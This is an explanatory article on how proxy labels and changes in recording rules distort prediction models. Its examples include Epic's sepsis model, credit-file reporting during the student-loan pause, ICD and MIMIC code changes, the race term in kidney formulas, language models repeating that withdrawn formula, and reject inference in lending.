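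### Is the measure of illness independent?

The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnosis codes, and patients who can't get to a doctor don't get diagnosed. In this sample, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker. If Black patients' illnesses more often went undiagnosed, the real gap at the cut-off was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions to 3.8.

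Test results do not depend on diagnosis codes, but they exist only for patients who were tested. If Black patients tended to be tested only once they were quite ill, their results would overstate how sick Black patients are in general, and the gap would look too wide. The two measures can therefore be wrong in opposite directions. Since both show Black patients to be sicker at equal scores, the gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

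Even a register that covers every hospital doesn't fully solve this problem. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) used state databases that track patients across hospitals, covering 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. Common readmission models missed a larger share of readmissions among White patients and produced more false alarms for Black patients.

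A false alarm here is someone with a high score who did not return to hospital. Some of these people stayed well, but others may have needed care and not received it, so the false alarms don't necessarily show that the models overestimate Black patients' needs. Wang and colleagues warn that such error rates can reflect gaps in care and can't reveal the cause of a disparity.

### When more data makes a cost model worse

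In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that when developers can't get a better label, adding more features to compensate can make a risk score worse.

Suppose a group of patients all have the same diagnoses, but half live near a specialist clinic and half live far away. Next year the nearby patients will cost $10,000 each and the distant ones $6,000. A model that knows only the diagnoses predicts $8,000 for everyone. A model that also knows the distance predicts both costs exactly. The hospital, however, wants to know how much care the patients need, measured as what they would cost if they all had the same access. The result depends on how need differs between the two groups:

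| Need of nearby patients | Need of distant patients | Error without distance | Error with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| $7,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $9,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $9,500 | $6,500 | $1,500 | $500 |

Using distance improves the estimate of need only if nearby patients need over $2,000 more care than distant ones. That threshold is half the difference in cost between the two groups.

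The general result has the same form. Let X be the existing features, Z the new one, Y the recorded label and Y* the outcome that matters. Adding Z to a model that predicts Y as well as possible changes its mean squared error on Y* by

V − 2C

V is the variance that Z adds to the predictions for people with the same X. C is the average covariance between those predictions and Y*, the outcome that matters, among people with the same X, so it measures how much the added variation follows that outcome. If the label is correct, C equals V and the error falls by V. If C is zero or negative, any added variance increases the error. In the third row of the table, V is 4 and C is 2 (in thousands of dollars, squared), so adding distance does not change the error.

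For a single feature with a straight-line effect on the prediction, this means developers should leave the feature out if, among people with the same X, it is correlated with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions. They should also leave it out if it predicts the label but is unrelated to the true outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use arrests, a common proxy for crime, to show how a factor can correlate with a proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Living there then predicts more future arrests but less future crime. Similarly, if two patients have the same diagnoses, the one who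 rarely gets to see a doctor may well be sicker.

They then returned to the care-management case, using artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the real ones while protecting patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available predictors, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients, regardless of the number of places in the programme. The larger model used race, which the commercial product did not, so this was not a test of the product itself.

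Developers rarely know C because they don't have the true outcome, Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small group of people, which may be too small to train a model on but large enough to check which features help. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, the usual advice that more features are generally better still holds.

### Epic's sepsis model

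Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis cases for its model from billing codes, although billing practice varies between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, and included antibiotics among the model's features. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. A patient whose sepsis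 nobody noticed or billed for would have counted as not having it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis risk scores on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The study counted 2,552 of these stays as sepsis cases because the patient either met the CDC's surveillance criteria or had a diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. The scores had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

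When scores of 6 or more counted as alerts, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught 33% of the sepsis cases, missing 1,709. About one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. A later review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

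Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

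An Epic spokesperson also told TechTarget that clinicians often recognise septic patients themselves, and that the model is meant to find the harder cases early. The 183 patients are the most relevant figure for that purpose. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, but that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients.

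### Scores from before the doctor acted

Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy depended on doctors' suspicions. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and noted when doctors first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy with progressively earlier cut-offs:

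| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, Epic's model was no better than guessing. Some of this decline occurs because a patient's file contains less information early in a hospital stay. To account for that, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, which is consistent with it also having relied on doctors' orders.

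The method may also have made the last result look worse. The researchers gave each stay its highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and relevant orders usually came earlier still. Other patients stayed a median of 86 hours, so they may have had many more chances to reach a high score, which could help to explain an AUC below 0.5.

In response, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients. An alert could help even if one doctor already suspects sepsis, perhaps by prompting a pharmacist to prepare antibiotics sooner, but Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. Comparing scores with diagnoses can't show whether alerts help patients, because that also depends on what staff do with them.

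### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to company documents obtained by STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*), Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

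*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and the original's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers used only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new model's AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. This suggests that Epic fixed much of the original problem.

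False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so one hospital's setting could work badly at another. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

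The AUCs are also high because they use each patient's highest score, a common approach that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) questions. A nurse sees only the current score and doesn't know whether it will be the highest. When Wong and colleagues assessed every score separately, the AUC for sepsis at any later point in the stay was 0.72 to 0.83. Staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

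This study's definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, also depends on doctors' decisions. It requires signs of organ damage together with a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case. The new model was sending alerts during the study. If an alert led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, it could have helped the patient meet the definition, making the model's prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

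Sepsis-3 may also date the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the new model typically alerted clinicians 1.9 hours before that point at Emory and 4.2 hours before it at MetroHealth. If the eight cases are representative, many correct alerts at those two health systems came after these clinicians would have wanted to start treatment.

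## Before and after a change in recording rules: credit files and medical codes

Recording policies sometimes change on a known date while the people in the files stay much the same. If the data change abruptly on that date, the new policy is the likely cause. Researchers call this a natural experiment because it compares two conditions much as an experiment would, although nobody set it up as research.

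Let t be the share of borrowers who are really behind on a loan, and q the share of those people whose lenders report them as behind. The late share in a credit file is then

r = t × q

If r rises sharply from one quarter to the next, either many people stopped paying at once or lenders started reporting more of the people who had already stopped.

American credit files drop most bad marks after seven years. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017) studied 246,000 people who had a mark removed between 2004 and 2013. Their scores rose, and they got more credit cards and higher limits, even though removing an old bankruptcy from a file doesn't make anyone better with money.

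The method's weakness is that t can change at the same time as q. In spring 2020 the United States changed its credit reporting rules just as the pandemic changed people's incomes and spending. The Federal Reserve (2021) noted that people with low scores began using less of their card limits, which probably raised their scores too. Researchers can address this with a comparison group that the new rule didn't affect, or with a measure of t from outside the credit file.

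### What a lender can record in Metro 2

Every account in the Metro 2 format has a two-digit status code. The U.S. Treasury's key includes codes for current and slightly late accounts, as well as 78 for accounts 60 to 89 days late, 13 for those paid off or closed, and 65 for those paid in full after a foreclosure started. These codes show how an account stands, but not whether the lender has excused the borrower from paying.

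FinRegLab's *Disaster-Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020) describes two special comment codes that lenders can add to a credit file, AW for a borrower hit by a disaster and CP for an account in forbearance, meaning the lender has agreed to suspend or reduce payments. A lender can also enter a D, for "deferred", in the field for payment terms or in the month-by-month payment history. The D stays in the history, but a comment code has no start or end date and disappears from later reports once the lender removes it, so someone who reads the file a year later can't tell it was ever there.

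The two main brands of credit score also treat the comment codes differently. VantageScore ignores missed payments on an account while only a disaster code is in force, but the code doesn't affect FICO scores. Lenders see the codes too, and FinRegLab heard that some had turned down mortgage applicants because of them, even people who were paying in full.

*Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) counted 68 million people who had a disaster code at some point between 2015 and 2024. It compared people in the same disaster who received the code a month apart. Those who got it first opened fewer new accounts and received less new card credit, although the code is meant to protect their access to credit.

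A missing code can be just as hard to interpret. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, lenders may use the new debt-settlement code only after verifying that the borrower has hired a for-profit company. A file without the code could therefore belong to a borrower who hired one but whose lender never verified it.

### How late student loans disappeared from the files

The CARES Act of March 2020 set a reporting rule for borrowers who agreed relief with a lender and kept to the agreement. If the account was current before the agreement, the lender had to keep reporting it as current. An account that was already 60 days late, for example, stayed at 60 days late unless the borrower caught up. In practice, lenders often reported accounts more favorably than the rule required. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports that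 about 8% of mortgage borrowers entering forbearance were already behind, and that lenders afterwards reported the vast majority as current.

Federal student loans had a more generous rule, and it lasted much longer:

| Date | What changed | Effect on credit files |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | The government paused payments | Late loans became current, but defaulted loans stayed in default |
| Late 2022 | The Fresh Start programme began | Defaulted loans became current |
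| October 2023 | Payments resumed, with a year's grace | Missed payments still didn't appear |
| October 2024 | The year's grace ended | Unpaid loans began moving towards 90 days late |
| Early 2025 | Loans passed 90 days late | Missed payments appeared |
| Late 2025 | Loans passed 270 days late | New defaults appeared |

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks credit scores using a large sample of Equifax credit files. According to its *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), borrowers who had been behind on their student loans in 2019 had a median score of 501 at the end of that year and 575 a year later. Scores for borrowers who had been in default rose later, from 564 in early 2022 to 608 in early 2023. Scores for borrowers who had paid on time throughout 2019 stayed fairly flat.

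The timing is strong evidence that the recording rules caused these jumps. A general improvement in people's finances would not have lifted one group in 2020 and the other when Fresh Start began. But some of the longer-term rise happened because bad marks count for less as they age.

Cooper and Haddix (2025), in *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers’ Credit Access and Credit Use*, found that average scores rose by 33 points among borrowers with a past student-loan default and by 14 among other student borrowers. Lenders acted on the higher scores. Among people who already had good scores, card limits grew by about $2,300 more for those with a past default. The payment pause also saved the average borrower in active repayment $280 a month, so scores may have risen partly because borrowers paid down other debts.

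FICO, which makes the most widely used credit score, reported a similar pattern in *Student loan borrowers at risk of delinquency when payments resume*. Average scores had risen since January 2020 by 26 points for people with student loans and 9 points for everyone else. Student borrowers had more room to improve because they started from a lower average, 663 compared with 716.

The New York Fed could also estimate t, the true share of late loans, because the Department of Education kept its own count. In September 2024, borrowers were more than 30 days behind on 15.6% of all student-loan balances, slightly more than before the pandemic. Those late balances came to over $250 billion, owed by 9.7 million people. Credit files showed a late share below 1%. The department's count was also shaped by a recording rule. During the year of grace, the department reset loans to current once they were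 more than 90 days late, so its total of late debt dropped in mid-2024 without anyone having to pay.

### The falls of 2025 and 2026

In the first three months of 2025, the late share in credit files went from under 1% to nearly 8% of student-loan balances. New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) gives the falls in score for newly late borrowers. The last column shows what a new student-loan delinquency had done to scores between 2016 and 2019:

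| Score beforehand | Newly late borrowers | Average change, early 2025 | Average change, 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 | −87 |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 | −143 to −165 |
| 720 or more | 0.4 million | −177 | −165 to −171 |

The scores reacted much as they had before the pandemic. They had stayed high in 2024 because nobody was reporting missed payments to the bureaus.

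By spring 2026, many of these loans had defaulted. About 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Their average credit score had dropped from 567 to 476 between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025.

The share of balances at least 90 days late was still rising slowly in the third quarter of 2026, from 10.6% to 10.9% (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*). But fewer people were newly falling behind, as the rate of new serious delinquency fell from 14.26% to 7.72% (Farrington, 2026, *New York Fed*).

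Scores have begun to recover for some borrowers. FICO (2026) counts 3.2 million people who had missed student-loan payments in the previous six months, and their scores fell by an average of 38 points in the year to April 2026. Another 4.9 million had been late earlier but had since moved to another status, such as being current or in a repayment plan, and their scores rose by 16 points. The national average was almost unchanged at 714.

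Recording rules are still affecting these figures. About 7 million borrowers were in SAVE, a repayment plan that courts blocked, and very few had started paying again by May 2026. Their loans can't show up as late until payments resume. That same month, the New York Fed switched several of its charts from Equifax's credit score to VantageScore 4.0, so anyone comparing figures over a long period now also has to allow for the change of score.

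Mortgage data had a similar break. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures many loans to first-time buyers, now requires struggling borrowers to complete a three-month trial plan before their loans can go from "delinquent" back to "current". FICO thinks this may partly explain why recorded mortgage delinquency spiked in January 2026 and dropped by April.

### Had the scores hidden distress, or did they now overstate it?

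One reading of the falls in credit scores is that student borrowers had been in financial trouble for years before their scores reflected it. Another is that the new scores exaggerate the risk on their other loans, which many were still repaying. Shams Blanc, who runs FICO's scores for the car industry, made both points in an interview for Cox Automotive's *End of Student Loan Relief Reshapes Auto Lending*.

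About 2 million people with car loans had a student-loan delinquency added to their files in early 2025, and one in five of them saw their credit score fall by at least 100 points. Blanc said the scores had "revealed risk that had been hidden for several years". But she added that many of these people had never missed a car payment, and that borrowers were four times as likely to fall behind on student loans as on car loans. People need their cars to get to work and can lose them if they stop paying, while a student loan has no collateral to repossess.

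She also warned about a misleading statistic, a drop of about five points in the late rate on car loans among student borrowers with subprime scores (below 620). Suppose 15 of 100 subprime borrowers are late with their car payments. If 50 punctual car payers join the group because of their student loans, the late rate drops from 15% to 10%, even though nobody's car payments have improved.

Blanc advises lenders to treat a score of 610 caused by a missed student-loan payment differently from a 610 caused by a default on a car loan. This sounds sensible, but FICO sells the score, and she doesn't report how often each kind of borrower later defaulted. Those rates would settle how differently lenders should treat the two groups.

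Economists at the Federal Reserve ran a related test on the earlier rise in scores. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies*, took the loans of late 2023 and sorted them twice, once by borrowers' recent scores and once by their scores at the end of 2019:

| Share of balances at least 30 days late | By recent score | By 2019 score |
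|---|---|---|
| Subprime car loans | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| Near-prime car loans | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Subprime credit cards | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Near-prime credit cards | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| All car loans | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Both columns cover the same loans, so the total doesn't change. The subprime rate looked alarming in 2023 largely because safer borrowers had moved up out of the group. A model trained on 2019 data would have underestimated the risk of borrowers labeled subprime in 2023.

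The near-prime rows may help to show whether the people who moved up deserved their higher scores. When they joined the near-prime group, its late-payment rate rose on credit cards but hardly changed on car loans. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (2023) also found unusually high card delinquency among people whose scores had recently improved. Neither result is conclusive, since the near-prime group also lost some of its best payers to the group above. Student loans were only part of the reason scores rose. According to Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*, the rise began to reverse in late 2021, three years before student-loan delinquencies reappeared.

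The 2026 data favour the first reading for people who defaulted. The New York Fed found that among defaulted student borrowers who had other debts, nearly 40% were behind on a car loan, 56% on a credit card and 20% on a mortgage. Among the wider group with any student-loan delinquency in the past year, FICO puts the share behind on a car loan at 20.2%, so roughly four in five were keeping up.

The missed payments therefore did indicate risk, but a car lender who relied only on the score would have misjudged many people. The overall damage to lenders is probably small, because borrowers who were late or newly in default on student loans held only 2.7% of car-loan balances.

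Developers have a longer-lasting problem because credit files from 2021 to 2024 record millions of people with federal student loans and almost no missed payments on them. A model trained on these files could learn that the loans are nearly risk-free, and testing it on held-out files from the same years would not reveal the error.

### Medical debts leave the files

Unpaid medical bills reach credit files when a provider passes them to a debt collector. Such a bill can result from bad luck or a dispute with an insurer, so it may be weaker evidence of a person's habits than an unpaid credit card bill. In 2014, Brevoort and Kambara at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau compared people's credit scores with their later payments. The scores understated creditworthiness by about 10 points for people with medical debts and by up to 22 points for people who had since paid them.

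The three credit bureaus removed paid medical debts in July 2022 and unpaid ones under $500 in April 2023. The second change makes a good natural experiment because people who owed $490 and people who owed $510 are much alike, but only the smaller debts were removed. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit to borrowers' access to credit, probably because these debts had added little to predictions of default. A federal rule to remove the larger debts as well never took effect because a court in Texas struck it down in July 2025, though some states have their own bans.

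Deleting bad marks may weaken credit models less than lenders often claim. Guttman-Kenney studied a different kind of mark, late payments during natural disasters. Hiding them for everyone in the affected areas would remove between 2% and 33% of all late payments from credit files, depending on how long the relief lasted, and would lower a model's AUC by 0.1% to 0.5%. Hiding every late payment of any kind would lower it by only 1.0%, evidently because balances, card use and other fields carry much of the same information.

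These small losses apply to models built on the altered files. A model built earlier would keep its old weights and score borrowers with newly clean files as if they had good records. Averages also hide differences between borrowers. In his simulations, borrowers whose late payments disappeared were offered lower interest rates and other borrowers faced higher ones, especially when the relief lasted six months or more.

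### One heart rate, two code numbers

Hospitals also change how they record things, often when they replace their software. In 2008 the intensive care units of the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC datasets moved from CareVue software to MetaVision. The switch changed the code numbers without changing the patients or their illnesses. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045.

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) tested what this did to prediction models. Public copies of MIMIC hide the real dates to protect patients, so most researchers had mixed all the years when they split the data for training and testing. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the year of each stay, then trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, as a hospital would in practice.

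All the models got worse over time, and the sharpest drop came with the new system. If a model has separate columns for items 211 and 220045, every patient after the change has a blank in the column the model learned from. A random forest's AUC fell by 0.10 for predicting a long stay and by 0.29 for predicting death, the latter enough to turn a good model into one not much better than guessing.

The researchers fixed this by grouping the raw items into clinical concepts chosen by experts, so that both code numbers went into a single heart rate column. The falls shrank to 0.06 and 0.03. The expert grouping worked better than the automatic methods they tried, which had no way to identify the two numbers as equivalent.

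Most of the damage therefore came from the column labels. The remaining 0.06 is harder to explain, because treatments and patients also changed over those years, and two systems may measure the same concept slightly differently. Mapping also can't recover anything the old system never stored.

### The new diagnosis codes of October 2015

On 1 October 2015 American hospitals and doctors switched from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) for diagnoses. The invented patient from 1984 had code 4019, for high blood pressure of unspecified type. ICD-9 had separate codes for benign and malignant high blood pressure, but ICD-10 merged all three codes into I10.

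Asthma is harder to translate. ICD-9 sorted it mainly by cause, as "extrinsic" (set off by something like pollen) or "intrinsic". ICD-10 sorts it by severity, from mild and occasional to severe and persistent, so a patient's old code is not enough to determine the new one. The government published conversion tables, but these can only list the nearest match.

Some definitions also changed. ICD-9 classified a heart attack as acute for eight weeks, and ICD-10 for four. A patient who returned to hospital six weeks after a heart attack would have had it recorded as acute in September 2015 but as old in October. A model that predicts readmission from recent heart attacks would give the same patient a different score in each month.

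Changes like these can look like epidemics. Heslin, Owens and colleagues (2017) found that the number of American hospital stays with an opioid-related diagnosis rose by about 14% between the third and fourth quarters of 2015, far more than in a typical quarter. The country's opioid crisis was worsening, so the jump is easy to misread, but overdoses and addictions don't normally surge on the day new codes take effect. An analyst can estimate the effect of the codes by extending the earlier trend to October and measuring how far the recorded figure lies above it, assuming the trend would otherwise have continued.

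### The race term in the kidney formula

Doctors rarely measure kidney function directly. Laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The estimate, called eGFR, is roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clean each minute. For a man with raised creatinine, a widely used formula from 2009 was

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

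The last term made a Black man's estimated kidney function 15.9% higher than that of a non-Black man with the same blood test result. It came from studies in which Black participants had better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. Many doctors attributed this difference to greater muscle mass, but the term depended only on the race recorded in a person's file.

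In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Here are the results for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre:

| Formula | If he is Black | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant only when their eGFR falls to 20. Under the old formula, this man could start if he was white but not if he was Black.

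The national transplant network banned race-based formulas for this purpose in 2022. From January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on the list who would have qualified earlier and to correct their waiting times. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years of waiting time credit. Hospitals could do this because the old creatinine results were still on file. The correction did not help people who never joined the list because their results looked too good.

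The race term wasn't arbitrary, and removing it reduced accuracy. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared the formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The 2009 formula overestimated the function of Black patients by a median of 3.7 units. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 and overestimates other patients' function by 3.9. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gives better estimates without using race, but fewer patients have had that test.

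Databases still contain values from both formulas. Laboratories switched at different times, and the Boston hospital behind MIMIC had dropped the race term in 2017. Few laboratories recalculated old results, and records often don't show which formula produced a stored eGFR. To a model that follows patients over time, the Black man's kidney function could appear to fall by 8% on the day his laboratory switched, and the other man's to rise by 6%, when neither had changed. The safest fix is to replace the stored eGFR with one recalculated from creatinine, age and sex.

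### Withdrawn formulas in language models

Chatbots learn from text, and decades of textbooks and papers contain the old kidney formulas. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine medical questions, five times each. Some questions were about formulas that doctors had abandoned, and others were about false beliefs about Black patients, such as that they have thicker skin.

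Every model gave at least some race-based answers. On kidney function, answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 justified the race term with the claim that Black people have more muscle and so higher creatinine. Answers to the same question also varied between runs, so a doctor might have received the correct formula once and trusted the model the next time.

The study is small, and much stronger models have since replaced all four that it tested, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often a current model makes this mistake. Its questions were also fairly openly about race or race-based formulas, and developers can anticipate such questions more easily than a routine request for a calculation. A harder test would give a model the 50-year-old man's creatinine, mention in passing that he is Black, and ask whether he can start waiting for a kidney. An eGFR of 20.8 would show that the model had used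 the withdrawn race term, while an eGFR of 18.0 would show that it had dropped the term but kept the rest of the 2009 formula.

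## Loans never made and credit histories never recorded

The pause in student-loan reporting affected records of existing loans, but credit data also have gaps where no record was ever made. A lender has no repayment record for someone it refused, and a credit bureau has little data on someone who has rarely borrowed or whose spouse held the family's accounts.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

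Banks want models that can score every applicant, not only people like those they approved before. Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, so that a model can learn from them too.

Suppose 1,000 people with identical recorded details apply to a bank. It approves 600 of them, and 60 of those (10%) default. If the other 400 would have defaulted at a rate r, the rate for the whole group is

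0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × r

The bank's records supply every number except r. The common methods fill it in differently:

| Assumption about the 400 | Their defaults | Rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They would all have defaulted | 400 | 46% |
| They are twice as risky as the approved | 80 | 14% |
| They are like the approved | 40 | 10% |

Every row fits the bank's records equally well, so no test on those records can show which one is right. Without an assumption, the bank knows only that the rate for the whole group is between 6% and 46%.

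The last row is correct if the bank chose randomly among these identical applicants, but probably not if staff relied on impressions they didn't record, as the loan officer who interviewed applicants did. Hand and Henley's *Can reject inference ever work?* found more generally that the characteristics of refused applicants can't help unless the analyst makes additional assumptions.

More elaborate methods also depend on assumptions. The Heckman model uses one equation for approval and another for default, and allows unrecorded influences on the two to be related. Its standard form assumes these influences follow a bell curve. Another approach uses a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts default but had no direct effect on the lender's decision.

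Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a study Bücker had co-written, which used this approach on 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had approved 4,000 of them, and 169 borrowers defaulted. Bücker and colleagues had chosen the number of months at the current address because it had almost no detectable effect on approval. But it also had almost no detectable link to default, scoring 0.33 on a test where Bücker wanted at least 10. None of the other 12 characteristics was suitable. Bücker thinks this was bound to happen, because a lender approves people based on whatever predicts default.

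The correction also left little usable information. After weighting to represent everyone who applied, the 4,000 approved applicants provided only about as much as an unweighted sample of 154.

Weighting fails completely where a lender approved nobody. Lending Club, an American online lender, published data on its loans and the applications it declined. Bücker found that the lowest credit score on any loan the company funded in 2014 was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had scores below that. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that the company received 180,903 applications with scores below 660 in 2012 and funded none of them.

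*Hidden Tails* also found that Lending Club recorded amounts differently for approved and declined applications. The amount on a declined application is the full sum requested, but the amount on a loan it made may be lower than the borrower wanted because the credit department could reduce it. A model that compared the two could wrongly infer that good borrowers ask for less.

A lender can also ask a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid other lenders. Chen and Astebro (2017) warn of problems with legality, data quality and cost, and say that this method, too, adds untested assumptions. Someone who repaid a smaller loan elsewhere might not have repaid the larger one they originally wanted.

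Practitioners still disagree about whether reject inference is worthwhile. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute its benefits to pure chance, while others consider it good practice that can moderately improve a model.

### Lenders that approved people at random

A bank can find r directly by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that approving applicants at random makes the missing assumption true by design, because the decision then can't depend on anything unrecorded.

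Lenders rarely have repayment records for applicants they would normally refuse. Banasik and Crook, in *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection*, tested methods of correcting for this gap on a sample in which the lender had accepted virtually everyone. Most later studies tested their methods only on approved loans, so their results can't show whether the guesses about refused applicants were right.

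*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a test at Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of these loans went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind on payments. Of the 39,579 loans it approved in the usual way, 39% went bad.

Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample has the same mix of people as its usual applicants, between 73% and 84% of those it normally refused would have defaulted. It would have been badly wrong to assume that refused applicants were like approved ones, but also wrong to assume that none of them would repay.

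The researchers trained a model with each method and tested it on the random loans. The last column shows the average share of bad loans if the lender approved the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants:

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them good or bad by the current model's score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
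| Assign more defaults than among approved people with similar scores | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to approved people who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman model (two-step version) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Label only a small, selected group | 0.817 | 22.1% |

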